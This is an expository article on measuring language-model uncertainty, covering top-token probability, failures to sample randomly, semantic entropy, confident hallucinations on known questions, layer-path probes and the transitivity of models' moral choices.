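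| Playing card | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.6 | 0.994 | 0.019 |
| Shakespeare play | GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.026 |
| Shakespeare play | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.979 | 0.4 | 0.026 |

The extra words made both models less predictable on the Shakespeare plays, but they made DeepSeek-Chat almost certain to choose the seven of hearts when asked to pick a random card.

A p_max of 1.0 on "heads" accurately predicts the next token, because the model writes "heads" every time. It doesn't show that the model represents the coin as two-headed, and in separate chats both models gave the correct odds for such games.

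### Chance and lack of knowledge

A fair coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads, and nobody can make a better prediction by studying it before an ordinary toss. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the world. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so learning the missing fact removes it. For example, someone who can't remember whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra can look it up.

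The top-token probability doesn't distinguish spread from doubt. A model might give "heads" 0.5 because it has learned that coins are fair, and give "Canberra" 0.5 because it hasn't learned the capital of Australia. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 1.0 may still know the coin's true odds.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain why by asking what a model's probabilities ought to be for a biased coin. The answer depends on the task. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time:

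- A model that continues text should match how often people write "heads" in that context, which may not be 60%.
- A model that predicts the toss should always answer "heads", which will be right 60% of the time, the most it can achieve.
- A model that reports the odds should give 0.6.

No strategy for predicting a fair coin beats always guessing heads, so training that rewards correct predictions doesn't push a model to vary its answer. But a user who asks for a coin flip wants a random draw, and a model that always writes "heads" doesn't provide one. Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state an event's probability in its answer instead of reading it from the token probabilities.

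### Checking the figures

The study by Toney-Wails and Wails is small, but five samples are enough for its main result because they read the probability of "heads" directly instead of estimating it by counting answers. The study's small size matters more for games with many outcomes.

The models' providers revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Toney-Wails and Wails put the remaining probability on a single "other" token and describe the resulting entropies as probably slight underestimates. For long lists of outcomes, the error can be large. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, so its true entropy is 5.25 bits. If each pocket were one token, a uniform model would have 20/38 of its probability on the visible tokens and 18/38 on "other", and the calculation would give only 3.27 bits. With 21 categories, the entropy can't exceed log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits, which is below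 the true value for seven of the ten games. The coin, the die and rock-paper-scissors have too few outcomes to be affected.

DeepSeek-Chat's result for the plain die prompt is also odd. The average probability of the answer was 0.3, yet all five answers were "4". If the model drew its answers from the reported probabilities, this would happen at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of the time. If "4" had been the top token in every sample, the average entropy would have been at least −log₂ 0.3 = 1.74 bits, but the reported entropy is 1.24. Some other token must therefore have been more probable than "4" in at least some samples, which doesn't help explain why every answer was "4". The row may contain an error, so it is safer to rely on GPT-4.1's results for the die.

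### Larger tests of the same habit

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked 200 times for one draw from a 50:50 distribution and 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. The results are counts of answers, not token probabilities. The coin column is calculated from the distance they report between the answers and an even split.

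| Model | Share of the favoured side of the coin | Favourite number, with its share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 42 (78%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 73 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 47 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.9% | 53 (89%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 42 (91%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.5% | 1 (33%) |

Gemini 3 Flash's result is compatible with a fair coin, since 200 fair flips often stray that far from an even split. But it chose 42 almost every time it picked a number, so its coin result doesn't reflect a general ability to choose randomly. Post-training often harms calibration, and it also strengthens the bias toward one answer. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was 5 percentage points away from an even split, while the chat version was 41 points away.

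The wording of the prompt matters too. When Jang and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o to pick a side at random, it chose heads 85% of the time. A belief about coins should not depend on the language of the question, but *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models were close to uniform on a coin toss in one language and heavily one-sided in another.

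The problem extends beyond coins. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. When each draw was a separate request, 10 of the models failed on every distribution.

A model can favor one answer too strongly for temperature to correct. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The instruction widened the logit gap between the two answers from 6.50 to 14.75, which gives the less likely answer a probability of about four in ten million. A 70:30 split requires a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Reducing the gap that far would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

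Yet GPT-4o could describe the distributions it failed to draw from. When it stated the probabilities of a fair coin and ordinary software made the draws, the results were within two percentage points of even. When asked for 20 flips in one reply, it also produced about the right number of heads, but heads and tails tended to alternate, and their order was the same in list after list. Each flip was therefore highly predictable from its position in the list.

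p_max on the final answer can be high even when the result is properly random. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models can produce reasonably random numbers with tools, or by working through the steps of a random-number algorithm. Once the model has a number that means "tails", it should put nearly all its probability on "tails", because the randomness entered earlier in the text.

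### Repetition without robustness

Researchers sometimes use language models to stand in for people in opinion surveys. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a survey question and treat the reply as one draw from the answers such people would give. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 100 pairs of a described person and a question, running each pair 50 times. For 57 pairs the model gave the same answer every time, and for 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

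When Jang and colleagues changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description, the average entropy of the answers rose from 0.21 to 0.81 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five options. It stayed at about 0.21 when they changed the spacing, punctuation and opening words of the prompt. Many answers were therefore concentrated under one version of the prompt but not robust to another, and repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this.

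### One answer in several wordings

Synonyms cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of France, and its first token is "Paris" with probability 0.45, "The" with 0.35, "It" with 0.15 and something else with 0.05. If the first three openings lead to "Paris", "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris", p_max is 0.45, but the model will answer Paris at least 95% of the time. Researchers call this splitting of probability among different wordings of the same answer surface-form competition.

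A high p_max can also hide doubt when the possible answers start with the same words. Asked for a country's capital, a model that always answers in full sentences may give "The" a probability of 0.99 even if several cities are about equally likely to follow. The choice of city comes several tokens later, where its name begins. Before that, p_max measures the model's commitment to a sentence pattern.

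### Semantic entropy

In 2023 Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other, which a second language model usually judges.
3. Put answers with the same meaning into one group, and estimate each group's probability from its share of the samples.
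4. Calculate the entropy over the groups instead of over tokens.

Suppose that of ten sampled answers, four are "Paris", three are "The capital of France is Paris", two are "It's Paris" and one is "Lyon". The entropy over the four wordings is 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives Paris a share of 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. The largest group's share, here 0.9, is the equivalent of p_max computed over meanings instead of tokens.

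The method takes a lot of computation. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a related measure of agreement that requires eleven answers per question, one greedy and ten sampled, as well as comparisons between them. Small samples are also imprecise. Ten samples will miss an answer that the model would give 26% of the time about one time in twenty. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, drew 16 samples per question in a test of reading comprehension and still found a semantic entropy of zero on most prompts, so the score can't rank those prompts against one another.

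Grouping answers by meaning also requires judgement. Wagner and Abend ask which group an answer such as "probably heads" belongs in. Semantic entropy doesn't solve the coin problem either, because ten replies of "heads" form a single group with an entropy of zero.

### When probabilities over meanings match accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why base models are often calibrated over meanings, even though they are trained only to predict tokens. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a total probability of 70% across all wordings, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training loss by making every wording of that answer a little less likely. Training should produce such a simple improvement, provided the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

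This condition implies that a model's probabilities over final answers may be badly calibrated on hard mathematics problems, because the model often can't predict which answer its working will reach.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 evaluations of models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share of answers in the largest matching group. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

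Base models became underconfident on math problems when they reasoned before answering. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave other answers. The spread of answers therefore made the most common answer look more likely to be wrong than it was.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism on base models from one family by training small add-ons to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were better calibrated. This supports the explanation, though the test covered only one set of mathematics problems.

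### The case for the first token

Sampling may be unnecessary for short factual questions. Gabriel and Wang argue that much of a model's doubt already appears at the first content-bearing token, such as the start of a name. They skip spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. Their score is

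1 − H / log₂ 100

where H is the entropy in bits. It is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equal.

They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. For comparison, they measured how many of ten sampled answers matched the greedy answer in meaning, and asked the models to state their confidence.

| Average AUROC | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
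|---|---|---|---|
| First-token score | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

The first-token score was significantly better than agreement in meaning in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so Gabriel and Wang claim that it matches sampling, not that it beats it everywhere. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. Stated confidence scored low, so the coin advice should not be extended too far, since a model may state the odds of a coin accurately and still be poor at stating how likely its own answer is to be right.

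The comparison doesn't show that the first token contains as much information as unlimited sampling would. Ten samples allow only a few possible agreement scores, so there are many ties. Gabriel and Wang also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the most probable wordings and can hide some disagreement.

Their score is based on entropy rather than p_max, and it can still be low when a model is only choosing between synonyms. In the Paris example, if the remaining 0.05 of probability is on one token, the entropy is 1.68 bits and the score is 0.75. A model split evenly between "Sydney" and "Canberra" has an entropy of 1 bit and a score of 0.85, so it would be rated more certain than the model that almost always answers Paris. The measure works well for short-answer questions because most replies begin with the answer itself.

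Manchingal and colleagues tested how well p_max itself predicts errors, using the largest probability at the first answer token of Gemma-2-9B, and compared it with semantic entropy based on 16 samples. On conversational questions about a passage, p_max had an AUROC of 0.774 and semantic entropy 0.709. On TriviaQA, p_max had 0.829 and semantic entropy 0.811 with a supporting passage, and 0.702 and 0.723 without one. This is consistent with Gabriel and Wang's claim that a single token can do about as well as a moderate number of samples when answers are short.

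### Committing to a token or to a meaning

Manchingal and colleagues' main proposal separates commitment to a token from commitment to a meaning. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the same underlying model. The adapters differ in size, learning rate and training sample. Each assigns a probability to every candidate answer, so each candidate has a lowest and a highest probability. The system commits to a candidate only if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of every rival. Otherwise it returns all the candidates that the rule can't exclude. "Credal" means using a set of probability distributions instead of one.

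Manchingal and colleagues apply the rule first to tokens and then to meanings. In their example, a passage about the festival of Diwali mentions special holiday meals, and the question asks what families make for the event. The first-token probabilities under the five adapters were:

| First token | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Adapter 4 | Adapter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "special" | 0.684 | 0.029 | 0.245 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
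| "Special" | 0.222 | 0.847 | 0.666 | 0.046 | 0.013 |

The system doesn't commit to one token because "special" and "Special" are separate tokens, though they differ only in capitalization. The lowest probability of "special" is 0.029, far below the highest probability of "Special".

To test whether it is committed to a meaning, the system writes out complete answers and uses every adapter to check whether they answer the question in the same way. Here it found five candidates, including "special food" and "special holiday meals", and all the adapters put them in one group. The group's total probability was between 0.776 and 0.872. There was no rival group, but the system might have missed a different answer. The probability of everything it hadn't written out was at most 0.224, less than the group's lowest probability of 0.776, so the system committed to the meaning.

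Besides concentration, this rule requires an answer to stay ahead of the alternatives across five ways of fine-tuning the model, which is a limited form of robustness. It doesn't test whether the answer would change if the question were reworded or the chain of thought were longer.

The rule, which doesn't require anyone to choose a probability threshold, made the system commit to a meaning much less often when the evidence was bad. With Gemma-2-9B on the conversational questions, the system committed on 47.6% of prompts when the passage was correct and on 3.6% when Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage with the wrong one.

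However, most of the gain in accuracy came from the adapters rather than the rule. When each method answered the 80% of conversational questions it ranked as safest, the credal method was right on 85.0% of them. Averaging the same five adapters and ranking by entropy gave 84.5%, while the unmodified model's p_max gave 79.0%. The adapters had also been trained on questions from the same collection, which gave them an advantage over the unmodified model. Running five adapters takes about five times as much computation as running one model.

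Agreement among the adapters can also reflect a trained habit. On a set of harmful requests, the Gemma system committed to a response 97.2% of the time, and that response was a refusal. On harmless instructions, it committed to a response 38.4% of the time. Because all five adapters share one pretrained model, they can also agree on an error that comes from pretraining.

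## Wrong answers given with high probability

A language model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer because it has learned a falsehood. It can also do so on a question that it usually answers correctly. A high p_max is then misleading even about which answer the model usually gives, because a small change to the prompt is enough for the model to answer correctly again.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on questions that a model can answer correctly. They named these hallucinations (false statements by a model) CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

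### Three checks

They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and also the larger Gemma-2-27B. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. An error had to pass three checks:

1. The model knows the answer. Given three worked examples, it consistently produces the exact right answer in one greedy response and five sampled ones.
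2. The model gives a wrong answer under greedy decoding when the prompt has a different opening.
3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

Two settings had new openings. The "child" opening is a message from someone who wants help with the tricky parts of a big school project. The "Alice-Bob" opening describes two students taking a hard test and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Both settings also included one worked example instead of three.

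Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's margin over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. They skipped opening words such as "The" and "answer" so that they measured the probability of the answer itself.

The threshold is the value that misclassifies the fewest answers when those above it are counted as right and those below it as wrong. Simhi and colleagues set it using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the child setting on TriviaQA, the base version of Mistral gave 18,916 right answers and 691 wrong ones. Because right answers outnumbered wrong ones 27 to 1, a threshold fitted to all of them would be low, to avoid rejecting right answers, and more wrong answers would score above it.

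Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above even the stricter threshold. In the child setting, about 20% of base Mistral's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Other researchers found similar overconfidence in chat models on multiple-choice questions. The larger Gemma model's errors had probabilities similar to or slightly higher than the smaller model's.

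These are shares of the errors, not of all answers. For base Mistral, 20% of the 691 errors is about 138 answers, or 0.7% of all the answers it gave in that setting. Confident errors on known questions were therefore rare, but a system that used p_max to catch errors would have missed a fifth of the 691.

### What counts as certain, and what counts as wrong

Almost any imperfect score leaves some errors above the best threshold, so finding some is not surprising in itself. The first check makes the result more informative by ruling out the simple explanation that the model had never learned the answer.

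The threshold for "high certainty" also differs by model. Simhi and colleagues list one example per model, and the probabilities for the three base models are only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. Those for the instruction-tuned models are much higher, at 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99. In the 0.99 example, Mistral names J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, although it correctly answers Scholastic when asked plainly.

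At least two of the six examples are not clearly errors. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. This is the standard term in ecology, but the answer key has "biodiversity". Its instruction-tuned version named Molly Parker when asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 series, but the answer key has June Lockhart, from the 1960s original. Simhi and colleagues had filtered out synonyms and near matches, removing between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors, but this filter can't detect a second valid answer. Some of the remaining high-certainty errors may therefore be right answers that the key doesn't include.

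In another example, the instruction-tuned version of Llama answered "hydrogen gas" instead of "hydrogen chloride", with a first-token probability of 0.98. Both answers begin with "hydrogen", but the semantic entropy was also close to zero, so the certainty extended beyond the shared word.

In the Alice-Bob opening, Alice is the smarter student, Bob only needs to pass, and Bob answers the questions. A base model that continues this text might write a wrong answer because Bob would plausibly give one. The child setting is better evidence because nothing in it suggests that a weak student will answer.

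### The overlap test

High-certainty errors could still result from random variation in certainty between prompts. If so, a second prompt would produce a different set of errors above the threshold. To test this, Simhi and colleagues compared the questions with high-certainty errors in the two settings using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 100 questions that share 43 have a similarity of 43/157, or 27%.

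For base Llama on TriviaQA, the similarity between the two sets of high-certainty errors was 27.4%. To measure the similarity expected by chance, Simhi and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of random subsets of the errors, each as large as the real sets. Their average similarity was 3.6%, which for sets of 100 would mean about seven shared questions. The real similarity was higher than chance for every model, dataset and certainty measure.

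Some questions cause errors in both settings, which explains part of the gap. When Simhi and colleagues used only those questions, the similarity for Llama was 47.2%, compared with 7.4% by chance, so the certainty also recurred across settings.

But low-certainty errors recur too. Equally large sets of Llama's least certain errors had a similarity of 17.9%, closer to the 27.4% for certain errors than to chance. The difference was larger for instruction-tuned Mistral, with 14.4% for the least certain errors and 36.5% for the certain ones. The test therefore rules out pure noise, but in the base models it gives only modest support for treating certain errors as a separate kind.

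These wrong answers were concentrated but not robust, since the model consistently gave the right answer under another prompt.

### More prompts and newer models

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the search with 56 more natural prompts and found that 9% to 43% of the errors were above the threshold. They also tested whether the models knew the answers by shifting their internal activations towards true statements. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions that passed the knowledge check, but less than 8% of those on questions that the models consistently got wrong. The difference supports the distinction between the two groups, though most errors in both remained.

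The follow-up also found that the effect of instruction tuning varied by dataset. On TriviaQA, the share of Mistral's errors with a first-token probability above the threshold rose from 17.6% before tuning to 22.4% after it. On Natural Questions, the share fell from 39.6% to 28.7%. Each version of the model had its own threshold, so tuning can raise the probabilities of wrong answers without making them harder to separate from right ones.

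The main experiments in both papers used the same three small models (7 to 9 billion parameters), so the follow-up is not an independent replication. Tests on newer models cover parts of the question.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions. When a model answered wrongly, they reworded the question, changed the instructions and changed how the model sampled its answer. At least one of these changes produced the right answer for 62% of the questions first answered wrongly. One right answer is much weaker evidence of knowledge than consistent right answers. For the typical question recovered this way, the models were right on only 17% (Gemma) and 13% (Llama) of the rewordings, and some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues also call an answer confident if it expresses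 no doubt in words, whatever its p_max.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, read probabilities directly from much newer models. The models had to decide whether a text contained a particular type of error, such as a contradiction. One of them, gpt-6-luna, gave its verdict a probability of at least 0.9 in 65% of cases. Only 77% of these verdicts were right, and the wrong ones made up 47% of all its errors. For four other models built for such decisions, that share was between 10% and 30%. A probability of 0.9 is easier to reach with only two possible verdicts than in an open-ended answer. The experiment shows that high-probability errors persist in recent models, but it doesn't establish whether the models could have given the right verdict under another prompt.

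For many commercial models, researchers can measure confidence only by asking the model how confident it is. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) did this with models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that stated confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How an answer forms across the layers

The top-token probability comes from the last step of a long calculation. The same model can produce both the right answer and a confident wrong one, so earlier steps might contain signs of an error that this probability doesn't show.

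A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. It keeps a list of numbers at each token's position, and every layer adds an update to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at a single position. The model calculates its logits from the hidden vector, which is the total after the last layer.

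The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the calculation that turns the model's final running total into probabilities and applies it to the total after an earlier layer. The result is the probabilities that the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose that a model is choosing between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia. After an early, a middle and the last layer, the lens gives Canberra a logit lead of −1, 0.5 and 3, or probabilities of 0.27, 0.62 and 0.95. On another question, the winning answer might have a lead of 3 at all three points. Both questions end with a p_max of 0.95, but the leading answer changed between layers only on the first.

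Lens readings from earlier layers can be unreliable, because the model was not trained to produce output from those layers and may represent information there in a form that the last calculation decodes incorrectly. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a small learned correction for each layer, fitted to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. This makes early readings more reliable, but they are still predictions of the final output, not decisions the model has made.

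A change of leader between layers doesn't make an answer unstable, because the layers finish their work before the model writes the token.

### The path of the MLP updates

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) used the layers to predict errors. They measured the shape of the path to the final answer instead of converting each layer's total into token probabilities. They tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 10,000 four-option questions on each of five tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag, reading comprehension (CosmosQA), choosing a reply in a dialogue (HaluDial) and choosing a summary (HaluSum).

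At the position just before the answer letter, they recorded the update m that each layer's MLP adds. The sum of the first ℓ updates is

s_ℓ = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_ℓ

The successive sums form a path with one step per layer. The path leaves out what attention adds, so it is only part of the residual stream and doesn't end at the vector that produces the logits.

Eusebi and colleagues described each step by eleven features. These include the size of the update compared with the average, whether it points in the same direction as the previous update, and whether it points towards the end of the path. Another feature measures how straight the path is, by dividing the distance from the start by the total length of the steps:

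‖s_ℓ‖ / (‖m_1‖ + … + ‖m_ℓ‖)

Steps of 3 and 4 in the same direction give a ratio of 1. If the second step is at a right angle to the first, the straight-line distance is 5 and the ratio is 5/7, or about 0.71. If the second step goes straight back, the ratio is 1/7. Four of the eleven features can be calculated from the others, so the description is simpler than one with eleven independent features.

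A probe is a small model that researchers train on another model's internal activations. This one is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature at each layer by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of error. Every feature enters twice, once alone and once multiplied by the top-token probability, p_max, so its effective weight can vary with p_max. Training favours weights of zero, which makes the probe sparse, and the nonzero weights show which features it uses.

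### Gains over p_max

Eusebi and colleagues compared the probe with p_max using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To calculate it, they sorted the answers from most to least certain, found the error rate among the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and averaged these rates. Suppose a model gives four answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer comes last, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.0625. If it comes first, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.52. A lower AURC is better, and the AURC of a random order is, on average, the model's overall error rate.

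The table gives AURC multiplied by 100, so a one-point gain means the average error rate falls by one percentage point. The last column is for a larger, less interpretable probe that uses the full hidden vectors from all layers.

| Model and task | p_max | Path probe | Gain | Full-vector probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 50.51 | 28.68 | 21.83 | 29.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluSum | 42.19 | 21.13 | 21.06 | 13.02 |
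| Llama-3.3-70B, HaluSum | 30.27 | 10.10 | 20.17 | 7.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HellaSwag | 4.57 | 1.82 | 2.75 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 11.09 | 10.86 | 0.23 | 10.74 |
| DeepSeek-67B, CosmosQA | 1.49 | 1.50 | −0.01 | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MMLU | 11.63 | 11.83 | −0.20 | 11.51 |

The path probe beat p_max in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. Its gains tended to be larger where p_max did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because an AURC of 1.49 can't fall by more than 1.49 points. Small gains can still be proportionally large. On HellaSwag, the probe cut the AURC of Qwen2.5-72B by less than three points, but this was a 60% reduction. For DeepSeek-67B on CosmosQA and MMLU, the path added nothing useful to p_max.

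A version of the probe that used only the path still beat p_max in 35 combinations, so the path contains information about errors that p_max does not. The full-vector probe did much better on some tasks, especially HaluSum, so the eleven features leave out some of the information in the layers.

The probe had the advantage of training on about 8,000 marked answers for each combination of model and task, while p_max needs none. Eusebi and colleagues did not compare it with a probe trained on the same answers but given only the chosen letter and the four option probabilities. If a model tends to choose one letter too often, such a probe could learn that this letter is more often wrong when chosen, and the same bias might explain some of the original probe's gain over p_max.

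### Equal probabilities, different paths

Eusebi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with nearly equal p_max to look for differences that p_max can't show. In one pair from Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, both answers had a p_max of about 0.97. The wrong answer's path pointed strongly towards its endpoint in the first third of the layers, then was unusually straight through much of the second half. The right answer's path did not have this early alignment, and more of its movement came in the first half.

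One pair can only illustrate the idea. Eusebi and colleagues also compared 100 pairs from Llama-3.2-3B on each of two tasks, with p_max matched to within 0.02. The paths differed mainly in the second half of the layers, particularly in the size of the updates. However, they selected the pairs with the largest gaps in the probe's predictions from among those it had classified correctly, so the comparison shows what the probe relies on but not how often it succeeds.

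The best evidence comes from sorting all the answers into groups with similar p_max. In every group except the one with the highest p_max, p_max had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6, partly because its values hardly vary within a group. The probe did better in nearly every group, so right and wrong answers with similar probabilities tend to have different paths.

The differences depend on the task. Qwen2.5-14B's errors were associated with large updates near the last layer on HaluSum, but with sideways movement around the middle layers on CosmosQA. Eusebi and colleagues describe the HaluSum errors as premature commitment followed by a late correction. In the MMLU pair, the wrong answer was the one that aligned early with the endpoint. But on HaluSum the probe's weights link earlier alignment to fewer errors, at least around the middle layers, so early alignment is not a general sign of error.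 In preliminary tests, probes trained on four tasks and applied to the fifth outperformed p_max only in some cases, so a new task would usually need its own answers marked right or wrong.

Probes may also help with errors on questions that a model can answer. For the published version of their paper, Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on internal activations that outperformed existing methods on high-certainty errors. In *HACK*, probes trained to detect errors under one style of prompt worked almost as well under others.

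A probe's success shows only that a pattern correlates with errors. An unusual path through the layers might produce the wrong answer, or a hard question might cause both the unusual path and the error. To find out which, researchers would have to change the updates at particular layers and check whether the answer changes.

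## Moral choices read from the first token

A moral dilemma often has no agreed right answer, so researchers can't check p_max against an answer key and can only treat it as the strength of a preference. On that reading, a model that gives one action a probability of 0.95 prefers it more strongly than a model that gives it 0.55.

Economists formalize this reading in a standard model of choice, where each option has a fixed utility, chance adds noise to it, and the person picks the option with the highest total. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that softmax is mathematically the same model, with logits as the utilities. A probability of 0.95 for one of two options then means a utility gap of 2.94, and 0.55 means a gap of 0.20. But the equivalence holds for any logits, including those of a language model that always picks the first option,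 so it isn't evidence that the gap measures a preference between the options themselves. In the paper's tests on investment choices, language models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but moving an option within the menu or adding a clearly worse third option could change the strength of the preference.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, made an early large-scale attempt to measure language models' moral preferences. They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each, and estimated the probability of each action from sampled text instead of first tokens. They asked each question in six forms, averaged the results, and separately measured how much the answers varied between forms. They warned that a model is hard to interpret if it answers each form confidently but changes its answer between forms.

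### Twenty-one choices between wrongs

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used first-token probabilities to test whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. They took seven principles (authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity) from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people treat as morally important. For each principle, they had a one-sentence description of someone violating it at each of six levels of severity. At the most severe level, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care) and a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty).

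Seven principles make 21 pairs. For each pair, Wasson and colleagues labelled the two situations 1 and 2, asked the model which was morally worse, and told it to reply with only the number. They recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token and rescaled them to sum to one, then swapped the situations and asked again. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. Five models, six levels and two orders gave 60 choice sets of 21 probabilities each.

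### Three tests for a ranking

Choices fit a ranking only if they are transitive. If a model treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disrespect, it must also treat cruelty as worse than disrespect. If it instead treats disrespect as worse than cruelty, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking can match all three.

With probabilities, transitivity can have several definitions. Wasson and colleagues tested three models of choice:

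- The weak utility model requires a single ranking in which, for every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked violation with a probability of at least 0.5.
- The high certainty model requires the same with a probability of at least 0.9.
- The general random utility model allows a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one at random for each choice.

Write P(x,y) for the probability of choosing x as worse than y. In a mixture of rankings, any three violations must satisfy

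P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

If P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both 1 and P(x,z) is 0.5, the probabilities satisfy the weak utility model, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. Every ranking in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. A mixture can produce values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, but these fail the weak utility model because P(x,z) is below 0.5 while the other two are above it. With seven principles, the probabilities must meet further conditions, so Wasson and colleagues checked by computer whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce all 21 probabilities.

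The table gives the number of choice sets that passed each test, out of 12 per model.

| Model | One ranking (0.5) | One ranking (0.9) | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

These choices are far from random. If each choice were a fair coin flip, only 0.24% of sets would fit a single ranking, and an average of 8.75 of the 35 triples in a set would be circular. Of the 24 sets that failed the weakest test, 15 had only one circular triple.

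The 0.9 test is strict. A set with 20 choices at 0.99 and one at 0.85 fails it, so the result of 8 out of 60 doesn't mean that most individual choices were close. A consistent judge could also reasonably be near 0.5 on two violations that are about equally bad. The mixture test is strict too, because small differences between probabilities near 1 can cause a set to fail. Values of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.92 pass the 0.9 test but fail the mixture test, since 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.92 is 1.06, which is more than 1. Some of GPT-5.2's sets passed the first test and failed the second.

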